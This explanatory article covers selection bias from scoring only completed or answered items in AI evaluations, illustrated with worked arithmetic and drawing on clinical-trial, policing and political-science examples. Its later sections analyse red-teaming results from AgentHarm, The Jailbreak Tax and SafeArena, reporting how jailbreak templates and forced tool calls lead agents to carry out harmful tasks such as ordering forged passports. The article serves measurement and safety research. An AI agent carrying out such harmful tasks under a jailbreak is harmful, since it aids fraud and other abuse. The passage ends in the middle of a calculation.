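# Selection bias from scoring only completed or answered items in AI evaluations

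## Unfinished items and the numbers an evaluation can report

Selection bias is the error that arises when the cases someone measures differ systematically from the cases they want to know about. It can occur in AI testing because models often leave part of a test unfinished. A model may decline some requests, answer "I don't know" to some questions, and run out of time on some longer jobs. Evaluators often drop those cases and average over the rest. The resulting average is accurate for the part the model finished but may not hold for the whole test.

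An evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and scores the results. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "test item" for an individual question or problem. An item can be a quiz question, a request typed into a chatbot or a job for a computer agent. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the grader that scores each result may be code (such as a script that runs tests on a newly written program), another AI model working from a marking scheme, or a person.

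### How an item goes unfinished

A model *completes* an item when it produces a result that a grader can score, even if the result is bad. A chatbot that answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia has completed the item, though its answer is wrong.

A *refusal* occurs when the model declines for safety or policy reasons, or when a filter around the model blocks the request. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to open a neighbour's front door without a key. An *abstention* occurs when the model declines because it is unsure, as when a chatbot is asked what year the village church got its organ and replies that it doesn't know.

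An *abandoned run* is an AI agent's attempt at a task that ends before the task is finished. An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. For example, an agent asked to book a rail trip with two changes might reach the payment page, hit its step limit and stop without buying a ticket. Runs that crash or that the agent gives up on also count as abandoned.

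Searching replies for stock refusal phrases is a simple way to find unfinished items, but it can mislabel finished ones. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of tests for social bias, checked 67 such matches by hand and found four false positives, all of them substantive answers with a refusal phrase somewhere in the middle. Agents may take several steps before refusing, so AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless agent tasks, marks a run as refused if a refusal occurs at any point, as *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains.

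Malformed output is another borderline case. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, gave eleven models 817 multiple-choice questions and counted malformed replies as wrong in the conditions where the model had to choose. There were 51 such replies among 8,987. Excluding them as unfinished would have raised the reported accuracy slightly.

### Three scores from one test

The *completion rate* is the share of items the model completed. Researchers who study abstention call it coverage. The *completed-only score* is the average quality, harm or cost over completed items only. The *whole-sample score* is the average over all items, with a stated value assigned to those the model did not complete.

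Take a quiz of 100 questions. A model answers 80 of them and gets 60 right. Its completion rate is 80%. Its completed-only score is 60 out of 80, or 75%. If a blank earns nothing, its whole-sample score is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The three numbers fit together:

whole-sample score = completion rate × completed-only score

0.60 = 0.80 × 0.75

Written as fractions, the right-hand side is (80/100) × (60/80), and the 80s cancel, leaving 60/100. The equation holds for partial credit as well as right-or-wrong scoring, and for harm as well as accuracy, provided that each unfinished item contributes exactly zero.

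A reader can work out either score from the other score and the completion rate. A completed-only score published alone isn't enough, because a model gets 75% whether it answers all 100 questions and has 75 right or answers only four and has three right.

An evaluator can give unfinished items some other value, *v*. The formula then gains a term:

whole-sample score = completion rate × completed-only score + (1 − completion rate) × *v*

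On a quiz with four options per question, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Setting *v* to 0.25 therefore gives each blank what a guess would earn on average, and the score is 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.25, or 65%. A penalty of a quarter point per blank would give 55%. The model's behaviour is the same in all these cases, so a whole-sample score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states *v*.

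The usual benchmark figure sets *v* to zero, mostly without comment. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes that figure as the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items and urges evaluators to define explicitly which accuracy they mean. The advice addresses a different ambiguity, between accuracy on one fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, but it applies just as well to blanks.

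Şenol tested a prompting method that has the model rate its own support for an answer before committing to one. In the main setting, the models answered 87.6% of the questions and were right on 89.7% of those. By the identity, they answered about 78.6% of all questions correctly, though this product is approximate because the inputs are averages over eleven models. They abstained on 12.3% of questions and answered 8.9% wrongly. A whole-sample score with *v* = 0 gives abstentions and wrong answers the same credit, which is a drawback if a wrong answer harms the user more than an "I don't know".

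AgentHarm reports an overall score and a second score for only the runs without a refusal. Its grader gives each run a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit, and a refused harmless task scores zero. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) uses both scores to examine why several defences against misuse lowered agents' scores on harmless tasks. The gap between the two scores suggested that much of the drop came from refusals rather than from poor performance on the tasks agents attempted.

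### Zero, unobserved or undefined

The zero in the identity is a factual claim that can be false. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open-weight models a tool for fetching web pages and 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page. They recorded whether the model called the tool and whether its reply was harmful. Suppose an evaluator counts harm only when it follows a tool call, and treats every other request as a harmless blank.

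Llama-3.1-8B called the tool on 70.3% of requests, and 60.1% of those calls led to a harmful reply. The product of these two rates, 42.2%, equals the harm rate over all requests because none of the model's replies without a call were harmful. Mistral-7B called the tool on only 7.8% of requests, and every call led to a harmful reply, so the product is also 7.8%. Its harm rate over all requests was 67.2%, because the model often answered from what it had learned in training without calling the tool.

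So before choosing a value for a blank, an evaluator needs to know what the blank stands for.

Sometimes the correct score is zero. If a model refuses to write a phishing email and offers nothing else a fraudster could use, the evaluator knows the reply's harm is zero, and that zero belongs in the average. Dropping the item would discard a valid observation.

Sometimes a result is *unobserved*, meaning that the model could have produced it but the evaluator never saw it. For example, a safety filter might block a biology question that the model may well have answered correctly. Scoring the blank as zero counts it as a failure, even though the evaluator has no evidence either way. Graders can also leave results unobserved. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that act as graders, one grader declined to judge a quarter of the items in one set, while another declined none of them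 on identical prompts, so verdicts on those items were clearly possible. The verdicts were also not missing at random, meaning that the gaps fell unevenly across the items, so the remaining verdicts were not a fair sample of the whole.

An evaluator can sometimes obtain a missing result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science allows for rewording prompts to reduce refusals when the aim is to measure a model's capabilities, and asks evaluators to document whether the model's safeguards were on or off. If the evaluator can't obtain the result, they have to estimate it or give a range for it.

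Sometimes the result is *undefined*. For example, if an agent gives up before writing a program, there is no running time to measure.

Medical statisticians have argued over this last kind for decades, because patients die during trials. Rubin's *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (2006) describes a trial of a drug for the nerve disease ALS that was to measure quality of life after two years, but many patients died before then. Other people on the project were trying to treat the absent scores as missing data. Rubin puts an asterisk in the table instead of a number, arguing that to choose any number would be to claim to know how a given quality of life trades off against death.

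He also shows how carelessly assigning zeros can mislead. In his invented example, a drug leaves overall survival unchanged and raises quality of life by 200 points among the patients who would live with or without it. If the dead are scored as zero, the drug's average benefit is zero. He writes that this conclusion "conflates facts with value judgments".

Drug regulators now include the distinction in their guidance. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020) defines an *estimand* as a precise description of the effect that a trial aims to estimate, and it states that measurements after a subject's death do not exist.

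Pham, Kahan and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death*, divided the 341 patients in one arm of a cancer trial into three groups. At eight weeks, 122 had a quality-of-life score, 90 were alive without one, and 129 had died. Scores for the 90 living patients were unobserved, while scores for the 129 who had died were undefined. An analyst who kept only the 122 scored patients would have treated these two kinds of missing score as the same. Pham and colleagues add that trials have often excluded patients who died, and that doing so does not correspond to any clear estimand.

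Whether an unfinished item's value is zero, unobserved or undefined depends as much on the quantity being measured as on the event, such as a refusal or an abandoned run. If a model refuses a question about toxic chemicals, the harm done by its reply is zero, its knowledge of chemistry is unobserved, and the number of factual errors per paragraph of its answer is undefined because there are no paragraphs. The FDA, the US drug regulator, similarly says in its edition of the same trial guideline that an uncollected measurement can be missing data for one estimand and irrelevant to another.

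The line between unobserved and undefined values isn't always clear. When an agent stops at a two-hour limit, the time it would have needed is unobserved, though the evaluator knows it exceeds two hours. Statisticians call this *censoring*. But if the agent was repeating the same steps and would never have finished, it is doubtful that such a time exists. Asking what a model would have answered if pressed raises a similar problem, because the answer may depend on how it is pressed. Pham and colleagues make this objection to asking how patients would have fared had they not died, since it is unclear what would have kept them alive.

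### The same item under two conditions

Most evaluations compare two models, or one model before and after a change. The standard notation for this comes from causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. A *potential outcome* is the result an item would have under a given condition, whether or not anyone observes it. Let 0 stand for "before safety training" and 1 for "after". For each item, S(0) is 1 if the model completes it before the training and 0 if not, and S(1) is defined the same way for after the training. Y(0) and Y(1) are the quality of the result under each condition.

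Ding and Li (2017) explain in *Causal Inference* that the basic difficulty of the field is that a researcher sees at most one potential outcome per subject. A patient, for example, either takes the drug or doesn't. AI evaluators can usually give the same item to both versions of a model and see both S(0) and S(1). (A model's output varies from run to run, so Anthropic advises several trials per task.) But they still can't see Y when S is 0.

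Here are three invented requests, with answer quality on a scale from 0 to 10 and Rubin's asterisk where there is no answer to grade:

| Request | S(0) | Y(0) | S(1) | Y(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how a vaccine works | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Summarise a news story about a robbery | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| List cleaning products that are dangerous to mix | 1 | 4 | 0 | * |

Before the training, the completion rate is 100% and the average quality is 6. Afterwards, the completion rate is two-thirds and the average score of the completed answers is 7, although no answer got better. If the refusal is scored as zero, the average for the whole sample falls from 6 to about 4.7 (two-thirds of 7).

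The training changed which items the model completed, so the 6 and the 7 describe different sets of requests. Statisticians call completion a *post-treatment variable* because the training affected it. Rubin insists that a causal effect has to compare both potential outcomes on a common set of units. In the table, that set is the first two requests, which form a *principal stratum* (a group defined by its values of S(0) and S(1) together). The effect of the training on their quality is zero.

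## Why scores among completed items can mislead a comparison

In the example with the vaccine, the robbery and the cleaning products, the completed-only score rose although no answer got better. It can also rise when every answer gets worse. The argument goes like this:

1. The change under study, such as safety training, alters which items the model completes.
2. The items it stops completing (or starts completing) are harder or easier than the rest.
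3. So the items completed before and after the change differ in make-up, and part of the gap between the two scores comes from the items, not from the quality of the answers.

Step 1 is often the whole purpose of safety training. Step 2 is an empirical claim, and if it is false, the conclusion fails too.

### A worse model with a higher score

Suppose a test has 100 items, 50 easy and 50 hard. The old model completes all of them, with quality 0.9 on the easy items and 0.5 on the hard ones. The new model's answers are 0.1 worse throughout, and it declines 40 of the hard items.

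| Items | Old model: completed | Old model: quality | New model: completed | New model: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 0.9 | 50 | 0.8 |
| Hard | 50 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.4 |

The completed-only scores are:

old model: (50 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.70

new model: (50 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.4) / 60 = 0.733

An evaluator who publishes these two numbers reports an improvement of 0.033. But on the 60 items that both models completed, the old model averaged (50 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.5) / 60, or 0.833. On those items quality fell from 0.833 to 0.733. Adding and subtracting 0.833 splits the apparent gain into two parts:

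0.733 − 0.700 = (0.733 − 0.833) + (0.833 − 0.700)

+0.033 = −0.100 + 0.133

The −0.100 is the true effect on the shared items. The +0.133 is the change of make-up, and it involves only the old model: its average rises by that much when someone deletes 40 hard items from its record. (If the new model also completed items that the old one didn't, the split would need a third term, the new model's average on everything it completed minus its average on the shared items.)

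The size of the error depends on how many items the new model declines and which ones. If it declines only ten hard items, its score is 0.622, and the evaluator sees a fall of 0.078 instead of the true 0.1. If it declines 34 or more hard items, it looks better than the old model. If it declines 40 easy items instead, its score drops to 0.467, an apparent fall of 0.233, which is more than twice the real one. If it declines 20 of each kind, its score is 0.60 and the comparison is correct.

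### The same arithmetic with real voters

Researchers who study representation often guess people's race from their names. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested several language models and older tools on this task, using 17,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. Of the voters it labelled, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 89.3% right. Pyethnicity, a neural network trained on voter files, got 78.5% right.

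But Haiku labelled only half of the voters, while pyethnicity labelled all of them. On the 9,088 voters that both labelled, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time and Haiku 89.3%. Under the split used above, Haiku's apparent lead of 10.8 points combines a deficit of 0.7 points on shared voters with an advantage of 11.5 points from the two being scored on different sets of voters.

The study also tests step 2. Haiku labelled 57.9% of the voters whose race pyethnicity got right, but only 23.3% of those pyethnicity got wrong. So Haiku mostly skipped the names that were hard for other tools too.

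Rewording the prompt changed Haiku's completion rate much as training might. In a trial on 200 voters, telling the model that the labels were for aggregate academic research raised its coverage from 50% to 82% and lowered its accuracy on labelled voters from 80% to 61%. Accuracy could have fallen this much even if the new prompt didn't make Haiku worse at labelling. If Haiku was as accurate as before on the 100 voters it had already labelled, it would have got about 20 of the 64 newly labelled ones right, or 31%, which is plausible for names it had previously declined to label. The published percentages aren't enough to tell whether the prompt made Haiku worse or only added harder cases.

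Selection sometimes explains only part of a lead. On Chinese given names written in the Latin alphabet, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the name's majority gender for 87.7% of the names it labelled, against 70.4% for the commercial tool Genderize.io. On the 2,308 names that both labelled, the figures were 87.7% and 80.9%, so Gemini's lead was about 60% smaller.

### Four types of item

As in the previous section, S(0) and S(1) record whether the model completes an item under each of the two conditions, so every item belongs to one of four principal strata.

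| Type | S(0) | S(1) | Quality exists under | Number in the 100-item example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed under both | 1 | 1 | both conditions | 60 |
| Completed only under the first | 1 | 0 | the first | 40 |
| Completed only under the second | 0 | 1 | the second | 0 |
| Completed under neither | 0 | 0 | neither | 0 |

The old model's completed-only score averages over the first two rows, and the new model's averages over the first and third, so only the first row appears in both.

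Social scientists call these types latent because each person in their experiments experiences only one condition. Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, gives an example close to the AI case. US election officials received an email, signed with either a Latino name or a non-Latino white one, asking what the sender needed to do to vote. The officials answered 70.5% of the emails with white names and 64.8% of those with Latino names. The experimenters then compared how friendly the replies were. Some officials would presumably have replied only to the white name, so the name's effect on the friendliness of their replies is undefined, because there would be no reply to the Latino name to compare.

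Among the officials' replies, those to Latino names were friendly 3.5 points less often, and the confidence interval included zero. When Coppock counted every missing reply as "not friendly", the gap grew to 6.1 points and the interval excluded zero. The second figure is well defined, but it combines whether officials replied with how friendly their replies were, so it doesn't show that the officials who replied were less friendly to Latino names.

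An evaluator who runs both models on the same items can tell the type of most items. This isn't possible when each user sees only one version of a model, or when a reader has only the published averages.

Lundberg and Cho (2025), in *Non-existent outcomes in research on inequality*, use an invented example to show that this selection can hide an effect completely. Maya and Nancy would each earn $40 an hour without children and $30 as mothers. Mia and Nia would each earn $20 without children and would leave paid work as mothers. Only Maya and Mia have children. A researcher who drops Mia because she has no wage compares Maya, who earns $30, with Nancy and Nia, who earn $40 and $20 and so also average $30. Motherhood then appears to have no effect on pay, although it would lower the wage or end the employment of each of the four women.

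Lundberg and Cho treat the average effect on wages across all four women as undefined, and ask about two other effects instead. Motherhood lowers employment by 50 percentage points, and it lowers pay by $10 an hour among women who would work either way. In an AI evaluation, the corresponding quantities are the change in the completion rate and the change in quality on the always-completed items. Statisticians call the second quantity the survivor average causal effect.

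The Heckman selection model, an older method from economics, avoids undefined wages by assigning everyone the wage they would earn if they had a job. Lundberg and Cho reject it because it changes the question from what people earn to what they might earn. The model also requires a variable that affects whether people work but is otherwise unrelated to their pay, and Lundberg and Cho doubt that such variables are common. Their objection to hypothetical outcomes is weaker when a result is merely unobserved, as with a refused exam question, than when it is undefined.

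### Completion as a collider

A causal graph of this mechanism has four variables: training, difficulty, completion and quality. An arrow runs from training to completion because training makes the model decline some items, and another runs from difficulty to completion because the model declines hard items more often. Training and difficulty also each have an arrow to quality.

Arrows from training and difficulty now meet at completion, which makes it a *collider*. In the full test, training and difficulty are unrelated, since half of each model's items are hard. Among completed items, half of the old model's are hard, but only one in six of the new model's are. Keeping only the completed items creates a link between training and difficulty, called *collider bias*, which shows up as a difference in quality because difficulty also affects quality.

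Difficulty here stands for anything that affects both completion and quality, such as ambiguous wording, an unusual language or a topic close to the model's safety rules. The evaluator may not have recorded any of these.

In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres illustrate the same problem with a civics class. Suppose a school assigns students to the class at random, and the class raises interest in politics but has no effect on voting. A researcher then compares voting rates only among students who have little interest in politics after the class ends. Because the class raised the interest of the easily persuaded students who took it, those who took it and still have little interest are disproportionately the poorest, who were the least likely to vote anyway. The low-interest students who didn't take the class include many whose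 interest it would have raised, so the class seems to reduce voting.

### Randomisation comes too early

Giving both models the same items doesn't prevent this problem. Both models in the 100-item example receive identical items, but the items they answer can differ because each model declines its own selection. Randomly assigning users to the old or new model has the same limit. It makes the two groups of requests similar before the models respond, but the requests that get answered may still differ between the groups.

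Policing researchers have long debated this point. Many studies compare how often officers use force against the minority and white civilians they stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, imagine an ideal experiment that randomly sends comparable civilians of different races into encounters with police. If officers stop everyone for assault but only minority civilians for jaywalking, the records of minority stops will include both offenses, while the records of white stops will include only assaults. Officers presumably use less force on jaywalkers, so the jaywalking stops lower the average for minority civilians and can hide discrimination. An earlier article, *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, found that the usual method can severely underestimate discrimination or miss it entirely.

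Completed-only scores can mislead even when completion rates are equal. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard items, and the old model's answers average 0.9 on easy items and 0.5 on hard ones. Suppose also that training changes only which items the model declines, not the quality of its answers. Before training it declines 20 easy items, and afterwards it declines 20 hard ones. The completion rate stays at 80%, but the completed-only score rises from 0.65 to 0.75. Montgomery and colleagues warn of the same problem in survey experiments where equal shares of each group fail an attention check, because different kinds of people may be failing in each group.

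Montgomery and colleagues also ran an experiment to show how large the distortion can get. They showed 1,205 people recruited online a short biography of Allison Eid, then a judge on Colorado's Supreme Court. For a randomly chosen group, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible US Supreme Court nominee. In the full sample, which leaned Democratic, the extra sentence lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.214 on a four-point scale. They then looked only at people who placed themselves within one point of Eid on a seven-point ideology scale. In that subgroup, the endorsement appeared to raise support by 0.257.

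The result reversed because the endorsement changed who counted as close to Eid. It made people see her as about a point more conservative, so the "close" respondents who had read about it were themselves more conservative than those who had not (4.6 on the scale, against 3.7). The comparison was therefore between conservatives in one group and centrists in the other. Only about 2% of the participants left the question unanswered, but keeping only a subgroup whose membership the treatment has changed biases a comparison in the same way as dropping unfinished items.

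### How often researchers make this mistake

Montgomery and colleagues reviewed the 75 articles with experiments that three leading political science journals published from 2012 to 2014. In 35 of them (46.7%), the analysis conditioned on a post-treatment variable, either by dropping cases based on it or by adjusting for it. Nine of the 35 conditioned on a variable that their own analyses showed the treatment had affected.

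The practice seems even more common outside experiments. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, quoted in the online notes *Pervasive problem*, looked at empirical papers in the top three political science journals from 2010 to 2015 and found it in about two-thirds of those making causal claims. For the kind of email experiment he studied, Coppock counts seven of 20 studies of legislators and nine of 29 studies of employers that wrongly analysed only the cases with a response.

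These counts show that people trained to run experiments, and the referees who check their work, often fail to notice the problem or let it pass. They don't show how many published conclusions are wrong, because the reviewers included variables that the treatment could plausibly affect, and the distortion in some of those studies may be tiny.

### Problems that look similar

The 100-item example has the same arithmetic as Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison points one way in every subgroup and the other way overall. The new model is worse on both easy and hard items but better on average. In the textbook version, though, the imbalance exists before any measurement. Suppose a company sends its hardest questions to its newer model, and both models answer everything they receive. The newer model may look worse overall while being better at each level of difficulty. Difficulty is then a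 *confounder* because it affects both which model gets the question and how good the answer is, and the company should compare the models within each level.

An analyst can bias a result by failing to condition on a confounder or by conditioning on a collider, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains. Splitting the 100 items by difficulty corrects the comparison in the invented test because difficulty accounts for all the selection that affects the scores. Splitting real items by difficulty may not be enough, because they also differ in ways that no one has labelled.

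Confounding also arises when users choose whether to switch on a feature. People who turn on a slow "extended thinking" mode may bring harder questions than people who leave it off, which makes the mode look worse than it is. If the company instead switches the mode on at random, the two sets of questions become comparable. Randomizing does not remove the bias that arises when the model declines some questions because the mode is on.

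Choosing benchmark items is also selection, but it happens before any model runs. If the benchmark's builder had removed the 40 hard items in advance, both models would have been scored on the same 60, and the evaluator would have found the correct difference of −0.10 for those items. The remaining concern would be whether the effect in the sample matches the effect in the population of interest, which *Revisiting Sample Selection as a Threat to Internal Validity* describes as external validity.

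The effect on the kept items may differ from the effect on all items. *Selection Bias Without Colliders* (2017) points out that selecting on a factor that predicts the outcome can shift an estimate even when that factor is unrelated to the treatment. Suppose the new model were 0.05 worse on easy items and 0.15 worse on hard ones. The average fall would be 0.10 on all 100 items but only 0.067 on the 60 that the builder kept. The 0.067 fall is the correct effect for an easier test, whereas the +0.033 in the original example is not the effect of the training on any set of items.

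### When the comparison is sound

If both versions complete exactly the same items, the make-up term is zero and the difference between their scores on completed items is the true effect on those items.

Different items are also harmless if completion is unrelated to quality. When the new model only drops items, as in the 100-item example, the evaluator can check this with the old model's answers. If its answers to the dropped items are as good on average as its answers to the kept items, the make-up term is again zero. In the example, the old model averages 0.5 on the dropped items and 0.833 on the kept ones, so the check fails. Criminologists can't run this check, because nobody records how an officer would have treated a civilian who walked past.

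A weaker condition is that completion is unrelated to quality among items with the same known features. An evaluator who has recorded difficulty can compare easy items with easy items and hard with hard, getting −0.1 both times, but must still decide how much weight to give each group. The condition can fail if unrecorded features affect both completion and quality. In policing research, Gaebler and colleagues defended the use of stop records on a similar assumption, called subset ignorability, which is that among recorded stops with the same observed features, race is unrelated to how much force the officer would use against a civilian of either race. Knox and colleagues reply that when officers discriminate in whom they stop and act on suspicions that are not recorded, the assumption holds only if separate biases cancel exactly. For it to hold in the jaywalking case, officers would have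 to use as much force on jaywalkers as on people who commit assault.

Pipal and colleagues found a version of this problem when they used Haiku's labels to estimate the age gap between White and Black voters. The true gap was 4.3 years, and their estimate was 6.0 years too large. The voters Haiku left unlabelled accounted for 4.4 years of that error. Black voters for whom it answered "Unknown" had an average age of 55.0, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters. An analyst who knew everyone's race and adjusted for it would still get the wrong answer, because labelled and unlabelled voters of the same race differed in age.

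Finally, the missing share may be too small to matter. On a scale from 0 to 1, leaving out a fraction *m* of the items can't move a model's average by more than *m*. *PowerBench* (2026) tests language models for bias in how they respond to requests that would shift power. Some responses hit its limit of 5,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model produces one at a time) and were cut off. Among responses to power-shifting requests in Swahili, models refused in 56% of the cut-off ones and 17% of the others. But cut-off responses made up only 0.44% of all responses, so they barely affected the overall results. Even when the overall share is small, the share within a subgroup can be large enough to matter. In Swahili, 5.37% of responses were cut off, mostly from two models, which the study excluded from its language comparisons.

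### What a reader of the answers sees

One argument for completed-only scores is that they describe the answers people actually receive. In the 100-item example, the new model's answers have an average quality of 0.733, regardless of collider bias.

Medical statisticians accept this kind of average for some purposes. Wen and Seaman (2018), in *Semi-Parametric Methods of Handling Missing Data in Mortal Cohorts under Non-Ignorable Missingness*, estimate average mental functioning among old people still alive at each visit, and say such figures can help in planning health care, since only living people need it. Kurland, Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *Longitudinal Data with Follow-up Truncated by Death*, also recommend averages among survivors for estimating how many dementia services a population will need.

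Kurland and colleagues also show that those averages can't be used to predict how one person's score will change. In their invented example, four people take a memory and thinking test every year from age 70. One scores 90 throughout, one declines slowly from 84 to 74, and two decline quickly and die before 73. A line fitted to the scores of whoever is alive rises by 0.92 points a year, though nobody's score ever goes up. A health service could use the survivors' average to plan care for 75-year-olds, but a doctor would be badly wrong to tell a 70-year-old patient to expect improvement.

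The defence is valid for an editor who has to check a pile of finished answers and wants to know how good they are, but not for a customer deciding whether to replace the old model with the new one. For every request the customer already has, the new model gives either a worse answer or none.

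## Harm among answered requests and harm among all requests

In most safety tests the requests are harmful and the model should decline them, so a high completion rate is a bad result, whereas a customer loses something each time a new model declines a request. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that such tests measure whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. The refusal rate relates mainly to likelihood, and the average harm among answered requests relates to severity. The average harm over all requests combines the two.

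*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) reports all three numbers for fifteen models, so readers can check them against each other. Its 110 tasks openly ask an agent to do harm, with ten tasks in each of eleven categories such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime. One task tells the agent to find a passport forger on the dark web and email an order. Each task has four versions, with full or partial details and with or without a hint about which tool to use first, which makes 440 in all. The tools are simulated, so no real email is sent.

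Each task has a rubric that lists what the agent had to do. For the passport task, code checks whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address, and an AI model checks only whether the email asks for the passport. A separate AI judge labels refusals. The *harm score* is a whole-sample score because it covers all runs. The *non-refusal harm score* leaves out runs labelled as refusals, which makes it a completed-only score.

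For Google's Gemini models, even the harm score excludes about 16% of the tasks. Andriushchenko and colleagues left these out because the programming interface returned an error whenever a tool needed no input. The Gemini scores therefore come from a somewhat different test than the other models' scores.

### One attack, two sets of tasks

The researchers ran the models with no attack, with forced tool calls and with a jailbreak template. (A jailbreak is an input meant to get round a model's safety training.) They used 264 of the tasks as a public test set and held back 132 as a private one. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the number of runs worked out from the refusal rates:

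| Set and condition | Harm score | Refusal rate | Non-refusal harm score | Runs not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, no attack | 13.5% | 85.2% | 91.0% | 39 of 264 |
| Public, template attack | 68.7% | 16.7% | 81.9% | 220 of 264 |
| Private, no attack | 12.0% | 73.5% | 37.4% | 35 of 132 |
| Private, template attack | 68.9% | 15.2% | 80.7% | 112 of 132 |

The attack raised the harm score by similar amounts on the two sets, 55 points on the public set and 57 on the private one. The non-refusal harm score, however, fell by 9 points on the public set and rose by 43 on the private set. From that score alone, a reader might conclude that the attack made the agent slightly worse at doing harm if they saw only the public set, or more than twice as good at it if they saw only the private set.

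Both no-attack figures rest on very few runs. Since each task comes in four versions, the 39 public runs could come from as few as ten different base tasks, and the 35 private runs from as few as nine. Chance probably accounts for some of the gap between 91.0% and 37.4%, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

Selection alone could explain the fall on the public set. Suppose the attacked agent did the original 39 tasks exactly as well as before and also took on 181 new ones. The overall average would come to 81.9% if the new tasks averaged

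(220 × 81.9 − 39 × 91.0) / 181 = 79.9%

which is an unremarkable score. So the attack need not have harmed performance on any task.

The same calculation gives an impossible result on the private set. If the original 35 runs had kept their average of 37.4%, the 77 new ones would have needed to average 100.4%, which is more than the rubric allows. So the attacked agent either refused some of the 35 tasks it had previously taken on or did better on some of them. The second explanation seems quite likely, because the judge's instructions allow low-effort attempts to count as non-refusals.

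The judge had to answer "no" when a refusal cited missing information or technical trouble, or when the agent raised moral concerns but still helped. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found in their logs that GPT-4o wrote a tweet discouraging self-harm when the task was to encourage it. A run like that can receive a low harm score without being a plain refusal.

### Whether an attack damages the agent's skills

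An attack that gets past a model's refusals may be less worrying if it leaves the agent too confused to finish the task. Comparing non-refusal harm scores with and without the attack can't establish whether this happens, as the two test sets show. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead used a baseline that agents almost never refused, rewriting every harmful task as a harmless one on the same topic. For example, the passport task became an email to a consular office about a lost passport.

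Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.0% on the harmless tasks and 81.9% on the harmful tasks it carried out under the template attack. GPT-4o's corresponding scores were 89.9% and 84.2%. The researchers concluded that attacked agents generally keep their basic skills.

The harmless set fixes the baseline, because its 82.0% covers nearly all the tasks, whereas the 91.0% covered only 39. But the score under attack still leaves out the 44 of 264 harmful tasks that Claude refused. The fair comparison is with the harmless versions of the other 220, and the published averages only allow bounds on that figure. The problem is much worse for Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 90.5% of the tasks even under the template attack. The close match between its two scores (68.1% and 67.7%) is therefore based on only 25 harmful runs.

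The harmless versions may also be easier or harder than the originals. Two models that refused almost nothing give a rough idea of how much this matters, since selection hardly affects their scores. With no attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 62.7% on harmful tasks and 67.7% on harmless ones, while Mistral Large 2 scored 83.0% and 77.7%. The gaps are about five points, in opposite directions. Claude's match to within a tenth of a point is therefore partly luck, and the method could easily miss a small loss of skill.

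Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEARENA*, had the same difficulty with 250 pairs of harmful and safe tasks for agents that use websites. Two of their five agents completed more of the harmful tasks than of the safe ones. Small, unintended differences between the paired tasks were often the cause. One pair asked for products under a certain price, from the weapons category in the harmful version and from women's shoes in the safe one. The shop stocked fewer weapons than shoes, so the weapons were easier to filter.

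The conclusion about skills still roughly holds, because if the template attack had made Claude or GPT-4o incoherent, their scores would have dropped far more than five points. GPT-4o mini is a possible exception. It refused only 2.3% of tasks under attack, too few for selection to matter much, and it scored 69.8% on them, compared with 79.9% on the harmless set.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoid the need for harmless twins. They take questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and make a model refuse them, so that they can put the same questions to the original model and to the attacked one. Their measure is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

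jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy among answered questions) / baseline accuracy

They leave out refused questions, with good reason, to keep the usefulness of the answers separate from the strength of the attack. One attack might get answers to ten of a hundred questions, all correct, while another might get answers to all hundred, with ten correct. Both have a whole-sample accuracy of 10%, but an attacker can trust only the first attack's answers.

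But the baseline covers every question, while the accuracy after the attack covers only the answered ones. Suppose the old model in the earlier 100-item example is the original and the new model is the attacked one. The original averages 0.70 on all items and the attacked model averages 0.733 on the 60 it answers, so the tax is (0.70 − 0.733) / 0.70, or about −5%, and the attack appears to improve the model. On those same 60 items the original averages 0.833, so the tax is (0.833 − 0.733) / 0.833, or 12%.

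Because the original model answers the questions freely, a researcher can easily correct for this bias by recomputing that model's accuracy on only the questions that the attacked model answered. The correction makes little difference when an attack gets answers to nearly every question, but at least one attack got answers to fewer than a fifth of the biology questions. Nikolić and colleagues also require answers in a set format, so a reply garbled by an attack may be left out of the accuracy figure instead of being counted as wrong.

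### Harm in runs labelled as refusals

It is tempting to treat a refused request as harmless and fill in a zero. The AgentHarm figures for Claude 3 Opus under forced tool calls show how wrong this can be. Its harm score on the public set was 29.5%, its refusal rate 84.5% and its non-refusal harm score 84.0%. The contribution of each kind of run follows from these:

harm from runs not refused: (1 − 0.845) × 0.840 = 0.130

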